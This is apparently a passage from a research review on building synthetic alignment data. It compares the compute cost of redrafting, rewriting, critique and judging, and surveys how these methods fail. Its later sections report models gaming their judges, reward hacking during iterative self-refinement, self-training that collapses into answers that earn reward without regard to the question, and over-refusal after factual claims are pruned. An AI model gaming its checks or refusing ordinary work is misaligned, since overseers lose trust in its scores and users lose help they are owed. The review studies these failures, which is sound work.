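| Rewrite rejected drafts and keep them all | 191 | 100 | 79 | 79% | 2.4 |
| Rewrite rejected drafts and judge again | 208 | 91 | 77 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Rewrite every draft, with no judging | 220 | 100 | 82 | 82% | 2.7 |

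Rewriting the rejected drafts produces more good examples than redrafting and costs less, but much of this advantage comes from not judging the rewrites. Rewriting also adds 21 bad examples to the dataset, compared with 16 for redrafting, and supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate those too. If the judge checks the rewrites, rewriting still produces slightly more good examples than redrafting, for slightly more money.

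The result depends heavily on the repair rate. To match redrafting's 72 good examples, rewriting must repair about 46% of the bad drafts, or about 54% if there is a final judgement. Without guidance, the leading models on RefineBench fell far short of either figure.

Judging first saves compute only if each judgement uses less than about 0.8 units. If the judge reasons at length and uses 2 units per judgement, judging first and rewriting the rejected drafts takes 341 units, while rewriting everything still takes 220.

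Written critiques also have to produce enough good examples to justify their compute. If each critique uses 0.5 units, critiques of 34 rejected drafts use 17 units, which could produce about six good examples if the developer drafted and filtered new prompts instead. To match that, the critiques would have to raise the repair rate from 70% to about 92%, which is demanding when direct rewrites already work well. If direct rewrites repaired only 20% of the bad drafts, the critiques would need to raise the rate to 42%, which seems more achievable.

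### When the failures are on hard prompts

The example assumed that a rejected prompt is no harder than any other. In general, rewriting and keeping everything gives more good examples per unit than redrafting if

(share of rejected drafts that are good after rewriting) / (cost of a rewrite) > (chance that a new draft is good and accepted) / (cost of a draft and a judgement)

In the example, the left side is 0.74/1.2, or 0.61, and the right side is 0.54/1.5, or 0.36. The right side shrinks when failures cluster on hard prompts.

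Suppose 60 of the prompts are routine and get a good draft 90% of the time, while 40 are hard and get one 15% of the time. The model still writes 60 good drafts out of 100, but about 24 of the 34 rejected prompts are now hard ones. Redrafting adds only 11 good examples, for a total of 65. The share of good examples falls to 78% because the judge accepts more bad drafts. Rewriting now needs a repair rate of only 20% to match redrafting.

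In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on 60 prompts and always fails on the other 40. A second draft then recovers only good responses that the judge rejected by mistake, and rewriting yields more at any repair rate above zero. Hard prompts are probably also harder to repair, so a developer can't assume that the 70% repair rate would hold.

### What matched-cost tests found on maths and code

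On maths, extra attempts have usually been a better use of computation than revision. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven methods, including Self-Refine and best-of-N selection, with majority voting, which samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei allowed majority voting as many tokens as each method generated, including critiques and judgements.

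In 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat majority voting, and ten results were reliably worse. All ten came from methods in which the model judged or rewrote its own work, though only two remained significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. With a 7B model, Self-Refine generated almost five times as many tokens as a single solution but had the same accuracy, 88.7% on GSM8K and 66.7% on MATH problems. Majority voting reached 92.3% and 73.0% with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine.

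Selection improved more with model size than rewriting did. Mirzaei had each model pick the best of eight solutions, then compared that with taking a majority vote among the same eight. Majority voting scored 8 to 11 points higher at 1.5B but only 1 to 2 points higher at 7B, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. The 7B model narrowed the gap mainly by agreeing with the majority more often. When the two disagreed and one was right, the majority was right at least two-thirds of the time.

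The MATH results are less certain because Mirzaei stopped every generation at 1,024 tokens, which hurts a method with one final answer more than a method with several votes. On the questions that every method finished, which were generally the easier ones, the 7B model's deficit with Self-Refine shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Best-of-N selection beat majority voting by 2.7 points on the same questions.

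Revision may do worse than independent sampling because it explores less. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with chains of revisions on competition maths and programming, and found that independent solutions did better for the same number of solutions. Padding the prompt with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower accuracy, so long inputs didn't cause the gap. But the revisions resembled one another more than independent solutions did, and the models reasoned for less time before writing them. In one chain of eight, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program three times, although the program kept failing a test.

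Even a perfect judge choosing the best solution from each set didn't close the gap on maths. But shorter thinking also meant that revisions used less compute, so comparing equal numbers of solutions somewhat understates what revision achieves per unit of compute. Asking for a critique didn't help on maths either, and a plain request to answer again worked better than an instruction to find problems and fix them.

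Sharma and Chopra (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Sequential Edge*. They compared revision with majority voting under the same token limits on five open models with at least 20 billion parameters, and revision did better in 43 of 45 settings. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six rounds of revision and 30.0% with six independent attempts.

The gap is probably that large because each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt that ran out of space was wasted, while a revision could carry on from the previous attempt. Consistent with this, revision with Qwen3-30B was ahead by 23 to 37 points on competition maths, which needs long solutions, but by only 2 to 8 points on multiple-choice science questions. Advice is rarely long enough for the limit to matter.

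### How much judging is worth buying?

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with a judge that writes out a step-by-step check of each solution. The judge checks every solution several times, and the solution with the best average verdict wins. With S solutions, V checks of each, and checks that are λ times as long as a solution,

cost = S(1 + λV)

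where one solution costs 1. Singhi and colleagues allowed their trained judge to write checks twice as long as the solutions, so checking a solution 32 times raised its cost from 1 to 65.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, the judge needed eight times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. It was more useful on harder problems, nearly doubling voting's score on a more difficult competition, though with 256 times the computation. A model that was only prompted to judge needed up to 16 times as much computation to do as well as the trained judge.

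Once a budget is large enough to justify judging, most of any increase should go to drafting more solutions. The best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer would therefore write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

A judge can also save computation by stopping a bad draft early. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied how often a judge scored unfinished maths solutions and dropped the weakest. With a strong drafter, checking every third step was about as accurate as checking every step and took about a quarter of the computation. A weaker drafter generally needed constant checks. With a large budget, a 7B judge did better than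 a 1.5B judge used twice as often. A judge could stop a reply to the care-home manager that opens with a refusal, but it can't detect a missing step in the advice until the draft is finished.

### When there is no majority answer

These results don't transfer directly to alignment data, because majority voting only works when a program can compare the answers. Seven replies to the care-home manager, for example, have no final answers to count. Mirzaei makes this point about prose in general, and suggests that self-criticism may well work better than the weaker alternatives that remain, such as picking a draft arbitrarily.

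The same applies to judging. Singhi and colleagues' judge had to beat voting, which needs no compute beyond the drafts. If the only alternative without extra compute is to pick a draft at random, a judge could be worth using on a much smaller budget. But judges may also be less accurate on advice than on maths, which would make them less useful for the same compute. In the 2022 comparison by Saunders and colleagues, the best of eight direct rewrites seemed to beat the best of eight fresh summaries, which is weak evidence that rewriting does relatively better on prose.

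*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) offers a substitute for voting that works on open-ended text. It measures how many words and short phrases each pair of drafts shares, finds the largest group of similar drafts, and picks the most typical member, all without a judge. When a Qwen model summarised news articles, the most typical of 16 drafts scored 34.3, compared with 33.0 for an average single draft. A draft revised with Self-Refine scored 29.8, despite using about four times the computation of a single draft.

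The score was ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. The selection method also rewards shared words, so the score is biased towards it, and a good rewrite in different words would lose points. The most typical draft may also be a bad one. If most replies to the manager are the same stock refusal, this method will pick the refusal, just as sharpening would.

### Paying once

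Majority voting and best-of-N selection use extra compute on every question a deployed model answers. A data pipeline uses compute for drafts, judgements and rewrites only once, and the trained model then writes better responses with the usual amount of compute. Suppose a developer uses the equivalent of 100 drafts on each of 10,000 examples, or a million drafts in total. If the trained model writes 100 million responses, the pipeline adds one hundredth of a draft per response. Generating 16 drafts for each response would add 15.

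An amount of judging that would be excessive in a chat product can therefore be reasonable for a small alignment dataset. Speed also matters less. Rounds of revision have to run one after another, which keeps a chat user waiting, but a data pipeline can work on thousands of prompts at once. The better responses still have to improve the trained model, though, and the same compute could have been used for something else.

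A developer can also spend compute on judging only once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 imperfect judges and reward models. Weaver chose among 100 solutions that Llama 3.3 70B had written to maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Its choices were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 69.1% for a simple average of ten highly ranked reward models.

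Weaver did better than the simple average because it gives more weight to more accurate judges. It estimates their accuracy mostly without labels, from how often they agree. If a share p of the responses is good, and judge i accepts a share aᵢ of the good ones and bᵢ of the bad ones, then

share that judges 1 and 2 both accept = p · a₁ · a₂ + (1 − p) · b₁ · b₂

Two judges like the one in the hundred-draft example would both accept 52% of the drafts. If each accepted 66% at random, both would accept only 44%. The extra agreement is evidence that both are detecting something real. Weaver estimates p from a few labelled questions, and finds the accuracies that best fit how often each pair of judges agrees.

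The equation assumes that the judges make independent errors. If they all overrate long lists of precautions, they will also agree more often than chance, and Weaver will treat that agreement as evidence of accuracy. This is a serious risk with advice, where developers have few labels they can use to detect the bias.

Running all 33 judges takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They report in the abstract that it cuts judging computation by up to 99.97%, though the detailed figures in the paper imply about 97%. They trained and tested the model on questions from the same task, so a developer might need to train a new one for each kind of prompt.

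The comparison between redrafting and rewriting changes when judging takes little compute. If judgements in the hundred-draft example took no compute, redrafting and judged rewriting would both use about 1.8 or 1.9 units per good example. The simplicity of redrafting is less of a disadvantage when the developer has enough compute to check every attempt.

### More responses or more prompts?

Developers can also spend the budget on new prompts. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, had DeepSeek-V3.1 write solutions to about 1,800 maths and 2,000 physics questions. They kept correct solutions and fine-tuned smaller models on between 1 and 32 per question. With Llama-3.1-8B as the smaller model, maths accuracy rose from 29.3% with one solution per question to 38.6% with 32. The results fit

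accuracy ≈ ceiling − A · r^(−α)

where r is the number of solutions per question and A and α are constants. Guo and colleagues explain the curve by supposing that the first few solutions cover the common ideas and later ones mostly repeat them.

They then held the number of training examples fixed and compared using every question with using a quarter of the questions and four times as many solutions to each. On physics, using every question was better at all budgets. On maths, the two did about equally well at small budgets, and using every question was better at large ones. But for the same number of examples, new questions that a model had derived from the existing ones did worse than additional solutions to the original questions.

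It isn't clear which result applies to alignment data, where a model often writes the prompts too. Prompts generated from dozens of different principles and types of situation may work like new questions, while twenty variations on the care-home prompt would probably work more like derived ones.

Guo and colleagues also had a model repair incorrect solutions for the training set, and found no consistent gain over using more correct ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on maths was 38.8% with repairs and 38.6% without, and on physics it was 32.4% with repairs and 32.7% without. But they only repaired solutions to questions for which they already had a correct one, and they showed the correct solution to the model making the repair. Rewriting has the least to offer on those questions, and the experiment didn't test prompts that never get a good draft, where rewriting has its largest advantage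 under the cost model.

### What a fixed number of dollars buys

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared equal spending on human and synthetic preference pairs. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, while their synthetic pairs cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and had another model compare the trained models' responses with reference responses.

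With small budgets, synthetic data worked much better than human data. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and after that the results levelled off or got worse. On helpfulness, the best human data did better for two of the three models, but only with a budget of $13,000. On summaries, human data did worse at every budget. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than spending it all on the better one. Human labels also didn't guarantee good data, since training on pairs based on Reddit votes made all three models less helpful.

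Banerjee and colleagues spent $1,068 on synthetic helpfulness data, of which $1,053 went on judging and less than $16 on writing the conversations. Judging a pair cost about 68 times as much as writing it, because a 32B model judged each pair 32 times while an 8B model did the writing. The ratio was very different in the hundred-draft example.

Most of those votes didn't change the label, because a single vote matched the final label 92% of the time on average. One vote per pair would have cut the total to about $48 but made the labels somewhat noisier. Spending the savings on more pairs wouldn't have helped much, since the results had already levelled off. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the limit came from relying on one small model for all the writing and one judge for all the labels. If so, a better drafter or a rewriting step would have been a more promising use of the money, though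 they tested neither.

### A rule for choosing

Nobody has compared all these options on alignment data using equal compute, so any rule is an inference from the model of compute use and from experiments on other tasks. A sensible rule is to run a small pilot and put the next unit of compute where it yields the most good examples. The developer could take 200 rejected prompts, write a new draft and a direct rewrite for each, and have people label both without knowing which is which. The labellers should be people because the pipeline's own judge may miss the same errors as the rewriter. Dividing each method's success rate by the compute it uses per attempt gives the two sides of the inequality above.

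If rewriting works better in the pilot, the developer should rewrite rejected drafts straight away. If redrafting works better, one more draft is worth trying first, and a second rejection is a good reason to switch to rewriting. In the example with routine and hard prompts, hard prompts make up 72% of those still without an accepted draft after one rejection and about 91% after two. A critique is worth adding when direct rewrites keep leaving the same fault. If more responses to the same prompts have stopped improving the trained model, the budget should go to new and different prompts.

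## When does critique leave the data no better, or make it worse?

The cost comparisons treated a judge's error rates as fixed. But a pipeline that keeps rewriting or training towards higher scores will also favour whatever the judge overrates, so the scores can keep rising after the responses have stopped improving.

### Overrated revisions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, then criticise and revise their translations for ten rounds. Each model scored its own work, from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25, and kept a revision only if the score went up. The study measures

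self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own output − the true score)

A graduate student scored samples of the Yoruba translations from three of the models. By these scores, the translations did not measurably improve over ten rounds of revision, but GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6.

GPT-4 was translating a sentence in which a speaker says that some four-month-old mice used to have diabetes and no longer do. Its translation said that four rats had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, GPT-4 left these errors in place and changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then to "he elaborated". The human score was −11 both before and after the revisions, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

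The rule for keeping revisions probably explains part of the increase. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and the judge's scores vary around the true score in a bell curve. The highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, even if the judge doesn't favor its own work. Scoring the final version again, preferably with a different judge, would remove much of this inflation, but not the 8 points by which GPT-4 overrated its translations before revising anything.

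Xu and colleagues found that accurate feedback from outside the model reduced self-bias and led to real improvements. Larger models also had less self-bias. GPT-4 and Gemini were less biased than the open models, but their bias still grew over the rounds. Self-bias can also start higher when the drafts are better. In a task that required using about 30 given words, GPT-4 used them all in roughly 40% of its first drafts and GPT-3.5 in about 2%, yet GPT-4 began with more self-bias, because a few missing words are harder to notice than many.

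### Does a judge prefer its own responses?

Self-preference means that a judge favours its own response over another of equal quality. A judge that overrates its own work doesn't necessarily have this bias, because it may overrate all responses.

Early measurements of self-preference often failed to separate bias from cases where the judge's own answer was better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference occurred mostly when the judge had itself done badly on the question, and long reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

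A judge that can't answer a question might also accept another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how judges voted on their own responses and on other models' responses. After this correction, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference.

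*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 20 models as judges on 100 everyday requests. The researchers paired responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw its own response beside a similarly rated one, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted how often the judge chose a given response in both orders when other models had written both responses.

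| Judge | Chose its own response | Chose a given response when neither was its own | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

In a study of 20 models as judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. *UDA* (2025) also reports biases in both directions, from −38% to +90% on Arena Hard. The 20-model study used two other models to set its standard of quality, so part of a judge's apparent bias could be a legitimate difference in assessment. As a check, three experts grouped responses by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels in 79.8% of cases chosen to be close.

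If a model judges drafts that it wrote itself, a general bias toward its own text doesn't favor one draft over another, because it raises every score. The bias matters more if the pipeline has a fixed pass mark, like the 9 out of 10 that Lowet and Kurzeja required, or if the judge compares its own rewrite with a draft by a person or another model. A judge with LongCat's bias would then accept too many rewrites, and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5's would reject too many.

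Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average and needed only a different prompt. Because most of the bias remained, and even its direction is hard to guess for a particular judge, developers should also measure the bias of the judge they use.

### Judges that have seen the earlier rounds

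The judge's context can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improve 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of the model scored an essay on a written rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. People with a humanities background scored every version on the same rubric, each seeing at most one version from any sequence of revisions.

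GPT-3.5's scores for the edited essays rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. According to the human scores, only grammar and punctuation kept improving, while depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or got worse in later rounds.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could judge these essays fairly well, but not as part of the editing conversation.

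Pan and colleagues varied how many previous rounds the judge and the writer saw. The judge's scores diverged from human scores when both saw one previous round, and diverged further when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per condition, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the human scores for its later essays rose.

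A model may also overlook an error because it is in the model's own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle identical errors in their own text and in someone else's. It reports a "blind spot" of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an average of 64.5% for fourteen open models. It also notes that appending the word "Wait" cut this by 89.3%, so the models evidently already had much of the ability they needed to correct the errors.

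Judging in a new conversation is a simple remedy for both problems. The judge should see the user's request, the constitution and the current response, but no scores or feedback from earlier rounds. The draft can also be presented to a critic as someone else's work.

### Training on the judge's mistakes

Judging answers in a new conversation doesn't stop a drafter from learning to exploit the judge if it trains on the judge's verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B write four answers to each of a set of school maths questions and judge them without an answer key. The model then learned, through direct preference optimisation, to prefer the answers it had accepted. It had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

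Suppose again that a share p of drafts is good, and that the judge accepts a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones. Then

share accepted − share that is good = (1 − p)b − p(1 − a)

In the hundred-draft example, the judge accepts 66 drafts when 60 are good. If training made the bad drafts more convincing, so that the judge accepted 90% of them instead of 30%, it would accept 90 drafts in total. The pass rate would rise by 24 points, but the filter would be useless because it would accept good and bad drafts equally often.

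The difference cannot exceed 1 − p, so this failure is limited when the model is usually right. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason and started from 84% accuracy, the difference after training was only 8.6 points. But many alignment datasets target prompts that the model handles badly.

Other judges also accepted many of the same wrong answers. Self-training raised the share of wrong answers accepted by Llama-3.1-8B from 48% to 57%, and by Gemma-3-12B from 76% to 92%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted 55% even when all three had to agree. After training directly against the panel, the panel accepted 73% of the wrong answers, and a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training accepted 85%, up from 56%. Shared errors like these would cause Weaver to make mistakes.

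When the judge had to write its own answer before assessing the one it was given, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain. The judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it had been following the answer it was shown. Training on the stricter verdicts prevented the inflation but didn't make the model noticeably more accurate.

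Best-of-N selection can have the same problem without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B choose among 16 of its own programs for each coding problem. Compared with writing a single program, this raised the share that passed hidden tests only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between that share and the share the judge passed grew from 20 points to 59. Writing its own solution before judging made this small judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong, but it helped every larger judge.

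Advice has no single correct answer that a judge could write down in advance. But before reading the draft, the judge could list what a good reply to the care-home manager needs, then check the draft against that list. Zhou proposes such rubrics as future work. Writing the list first would keep a persuasive draft from influencing the criteria, though the judge could still leave out something important.

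Human labels are a better check if they weren't used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judging prompt that reached 80% agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it. Agreement was 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories, which implies about 41% on the other 39 if each repository counted equally.

### Several rounds of self-training

Even a signal that starts out accurate can fail if training continues for too long. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each maths problem, then used reinforcement learning to reward those that reached the most common final answer.

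At first, this worked about as well as training with an answer key. With all three training sets, accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. But with the hardest set, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy from training with the answer key kept improving.

The simplest way to earn this reward is to give the same answer to every problem. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. In alignment data, the equivalent might be a polite refusal that suits almost any prompt and gives a judge little to object to.

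Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of labelled problems to decide when to stop. The model's reward and its distance from the original model, which can be measured without labels, both jumped just as accuracy fell, so they can also serve as a warning. A sudden improvement in a judge's scores is therefore a reason to read the responses before continuing.

Self-training does not always end in collapse. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. The researchers discarded solutions whose verdicts were too divided, then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions.

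| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% |
| One round with the answer key | 46.6% |
| One self-judged round, then one with the answer key | 53.2% |
| Two self-judged rounds, then one with the answer key | 52.6% |

The first round provided most of the gain. The third-round figure also overstates the third round's benefit, because it is the best result from four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. The other three settings scored between 40.4% and 42.6%, below the best second-round result.

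The chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% before training to 78.8% after three rounds. The model became more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve. Unlike in Song and colleagues' experiments, it didn't lose rare correct solutions.

The judge's most common error was rejecting correct solutions. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, it rejected 24 of the correct ones and accepted 21 of the incorrect ones. After one round of training, it rejected 19 correct solutions and accepted 9 incorrect ones, so learning to solve the puzzles had also made it a better judge.

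Critique worked well in this study when the model was large enough. The researchers had the model revise rejected solutions using its own feedback, then trained it to prefer the revisions it accepted. This brought Gemma 3 12B to 52.8%, almost equal to the 53.6% from one round with the answer key, but the 1B model gained nothing.

The gains were much smaller on a broader collection of problems, many of which had no easily checked answer. One self-judged round raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 75.8% to 77.4% on one maths test and left it at about 89% on an easier one. Doubling the training data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs slightly lowered the scores on two of the tests. Alignment data is probably more like this collection than like the puzzles.

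### Rewriting good drafts

Revision can also damage responses that needed no repair. Qi and colleagues checked 100 of Gemma 3 4B's solutions before and after a single revision. The revision corrected 27 of the 41 wrong solutions but spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones. If those rates held for a model that wrote better first drafts, revising every solution would lower accuracy once more than about 76% of the drafts were right.

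This happens partly because a critic asked to find a fault will usually name one, as CriticGPT did when it reported nonexistent bugs. The rewriter then has to change something, and adding text is an easy way to appear to address the criticism. In the HelpSteer3 experiments, a model that criticised and edited its own responses made them 63% longer without improving its score on the difficult requests.

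Rewriting may also make a dataset more uniform. Xu and colleagues warn that models may favour text that mirrors their own style, which would reduce variety, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies style as one influence on self-preference. This loss of variety is hard to see in scores for individual responses. It is fine for one reply to the care-home manager to open by praising the manager's honesty, but a model trained on a thousand such replies may open that way every time.

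A developer can look for these changes by comparing all the drafts with all the rewrites. Useful measures include the average length, the most common opening words, the share of responses that contain stock caveats, and the share that the rewriter left unchanged. A fresh judge can then compare each rewrite with its draft in both orders, and the developer can keep the draft unless the judge prefers the rewrite both times.

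### Removing true claims on purpose

Developers sometimes use rewrites to remove correct information. If the fine-tuning examples are full of facts the model doesn't know, the model may learn to make confident claims whether or not it knows they are true.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by editing about 3,500 crowd-sourced conversations to match Qwen3-4B's existing knowledge. GPT-5-mini split each response into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the Qwen base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. GPT-5-mini then removed the factual claims that didn't count as known, a fifth of the total, whether or not they were true. If too little was left, it could replace the response with a refusal.

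The researchers trained Qwen on the original and rewritten responses, then asked each model questions on 500 people and on a more varied set of 500 subjects. They also tested an existing method that removes only claims that the base model assigns a low probability.

| Test and training data | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original responses | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
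| Biographies, low-probability claims removed | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Biographies, unknown claims removed | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |
| Varied subjects, original responses | 8,059 | 76.6% | 2 |
| Varied subjects, low-probability claims removed | 8,111 | 81.2% | 0 |
| Varied subjects, unknown claims removed | 6,157 | 84.2% | 55 |

On biographies, removing unknown claims eliminated about 7,000 unsupported claims from the model's answers, along with 2,500 supported ones. On the varied subjects, it eliminated more supported claims (1,900) than unsupported ones (about 1,300). The milder method lost almost no supported claims on either test, but it left more unsupported ones.

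A single score can hide this trade-off. One common measure of factual accuracy counts a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every question would score 100. On that measure, the biography score rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their result reflects more cautious answering, not better factual writing at the same coverage. Most refusals on the two tests concerned subjects that the ordinary model got wrong. But the cautious model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

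A controlled experiment kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only the share of known claims in the other responses. When those responses contained only known claims, the model refused 214 of the 500 biography questions, and 51.8% of the claims in its answers were supported. When they contained only unknown claims, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. Evidently, the model learned when to answer both from the examples of refusal and from the content of ordinary responses.

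Whether the rewritten data is better depends on what the model is for. A model that writes biographies without looking anything up should probably make fewer claims. But if a small model couldn't reliably recall how to store insulin, the same procedure might remove the warning about spoiled insulin from the reply to the care-home manager. The reply would then contain fewer claims that the model might get wrong, but it would be less useful to the residents.
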